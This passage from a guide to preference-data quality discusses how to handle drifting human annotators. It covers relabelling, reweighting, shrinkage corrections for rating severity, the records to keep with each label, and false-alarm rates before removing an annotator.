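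The samples must be random even when the project team suspects a particular bias. If reviewers relabel only the pairs in which an annotator chose the longer answer, they can only change choices from longer to shorter. They would correct accidental choices of the longer answer but leave accidental choices of the shorter one, which could bias the labels towards short answers.

### Choosing a remedy

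*Users as Annotators* (2025) lists retraining annotators and filtering out poor labels as common responses when quality falls below a threshold. Retraining improves only future labels, so the project still has to decide what to do with the labels it already has.

| Cause | Future labels | Labels already collected |
|---|---|---|
| An annotator has become careless | Review workload and pay, then retrain | Relabel a sample, then give the rest less weight or replace them |
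| Many annotators share a preference that the guidelines don't support | Clarify the guidelines and retrain everyone | Relabel pairs that the preference could have decided |
| Annotators have found a better criterion | Add it to the guidelines | Relabel under the new version, or keep the versions separate |
| Ratings have become harsher or milder | Provide examples for each rating | Correct for severity |
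| The tasks have become harder | Train on the new kinds of task | Relabel difficult types and estimate quality for each type |
| Someone else is using the account | Establish who is doing the work | Discard labels from the handover unless an audit supports them |

Discarding the affected labels is the simplest remedy, but it can waste useful data. If an annotator's random errors rise from 10% to 20%, each label on a close pair still carries about 56% as much information as before, so giving these labels less weight makes more sense than deleting them. If the errors favour long or flattering answers, a lower weight reduces the bias without removing it, and replacing the labels is safer. Deletion can also change what the dataset covers, for example if the annotator had labelled most of the medical questions in Portuguese. Reweighting by topic can restore the balance, but only if enough good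 labels remain on each topic.

Discounting older labels is a poor response to this kind of alarm, because the newest labels are the suspect ones.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* proposes another response, in which a model uses a person's recent accuracy to decide whether to send them the next item or label it itself. This could suit short lapses caused by fatigue. The tests used simulated experts on tasks with known answers, so the method would be harder to apply to preferences. It would also replace some of the human preferences the project set out to collect.

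### Correcting ratings for severity

If annotators rate the same frozen answers 70 out of 100 in March and 64 in June, the project can add 6 points to the June ratings. If they became stricter about tone but not accuracy, the project needs to correct each quality separately.

Correcting individual annotators is harder, because each may have rated only a few answers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adapts a standard statistical method called shrinkage. It models annotator $j$'s rating of answer $i$ as

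$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, r_i + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for the answer. The offset $\beta_j$ reflects how generous the annotator is in general, the slope $\alpha_j$ how strongly their ratings respond to the score, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is noise. The method estimates the offset and slope for each annotator, then moves them towards the average for everyone. The annotator's own estimate has the weight

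$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ measures how much annotators truly differ and $V_j$ how uncertain the individual estimate is. For example, an annotator's estimated offset might be 45 when the average is 60. If $\tau^2$ and $V_j$ are both 100, the weight is one half and the method uses 52.5. With four times as many ratings, $V_j$ falls to about 25, the weight rises to 0.8, and the offset becomes 48.

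Raj tested this on 1,394 people in PRISM. Compared with a single correction for everyone, it reduced the typical error in predicting people's ratings by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. The reduction was still 7.55% when Raj fitted the method to each person's earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, though PRISM did not follow people through months of paid labelling.

The method began to help once a person had given five ratings, and with about three it did worse than the common correction. Even with all the data, predictions got worse for 28.1% of people. Raj warns that the method can pull people with unusual views towards the average, and recommends an audit when those views matter.

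The correction makes little difference to preference labels. As long as an annotator's slope is positive, it never changes which of two answers scores higher, so accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.34%. On MultiPref, a dataset of ordered preference categories, it reduced error by only 0.47%. The correction is therefore mainly useful for absolute ratings.

It also assumes that each annotator's offset and slope are constant. A project could handle drift by estimating them separately for each month, but each estimate would rest on fewer ratings. If all the annotators became harsher together, the average would move too, and shrinking towards it would not remove the shared drift. The project would still need frozen items to measure the shared drift.

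### What to record with every label

Most of these remedies depend on records that a project can't reconstruct later. Each label needs at least four.

| Record | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A code for the annotator | Remove or correct one person's labels without discarding everyone's |
| Date and time | Find labels made after a change began, and compare times of day |
| Version of the guidelines | Separate an intended change from drift |
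| Model and version behind each answer | Separate harder tasks from poorer judgment |

The team also needs a record of which labels went into each reward model. Otherwise, it could identify 1,700 bad labels without knowing which models to retrain. When reviewers replace a label, the team should keep the original as evidence of how the annotator's judgment changed.

These records also show when people worked and how fast. Choices between answers about religion or politics can reveal personal beliefs. Model training needs only each annotator's code, so the project can store names separately, limit who can link names to codes, and delete the link once it has settled pay and disputes. None of the remedies above requires screen recordings or a log of every keystroke.

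### Before removing an annotator

A steady annotator with a 10% error rate who labels 50 gold items a week will label about 2,500 in a year. That annotator is almost certain to trigger a false alarm during the year if the threshold is 3. The chance falls to about 47% with a threshold of 5 and 3% with a threshold of 8. A project that removed people after a single alarm at a threshold of 5 could lose nearly half of its steady annotators within a year.

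The share of alarms that are false depends on how often annotators' accuracy really declines. If this happens to one annotator in the workforce of 100 each month, about five in six alarms at a threshold of 5 are false. After the 50-item retest, about 44% of the confirmed alarms are still false. With a threshold of 8 and the same retest, that share falls to about 4%. A project could therefore use the lower threshold to hold labels and start a conversation with the annotator, and require the higher one before removing anyone.

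Reviewing more of an annotator's ordinary work would give better evidence, but Liu and colleagues estimate that this could take several hundred labels. Zhang and colleagues mostly responded to poor quality in Community Alignment by giving annotators extra guidance rather than removing them. Guidance is also cheaper than recruiting replacements if the cause turns out to be an unclear rule.

Using the same threshold for every annotator puts those who label more at a disadvantage. Someone who labels 2,000 pairs a week sees twice as many gold items as someone who labels 1,000, and so gets twice as many false alarms a month. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* raises a similar concern about comparing hospitals that treat different numbers of patients. Annotators who get the hardest topics are also at a disadvantage unless the chart adjusts for difficulty.

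Annotators should be able to see the items that counted against them and challenge the answers, since a gold answer may be wrong or out of date. The project would have to retire items that annotators have seen, but this matters much less than losing a good annotator. It can hold the labels during a review and still pay for work already done. Someone who has been taken off the work has no chance to show that they have improved, so a paid retest a few weeks later would be useful before the project makes the removal permanent.
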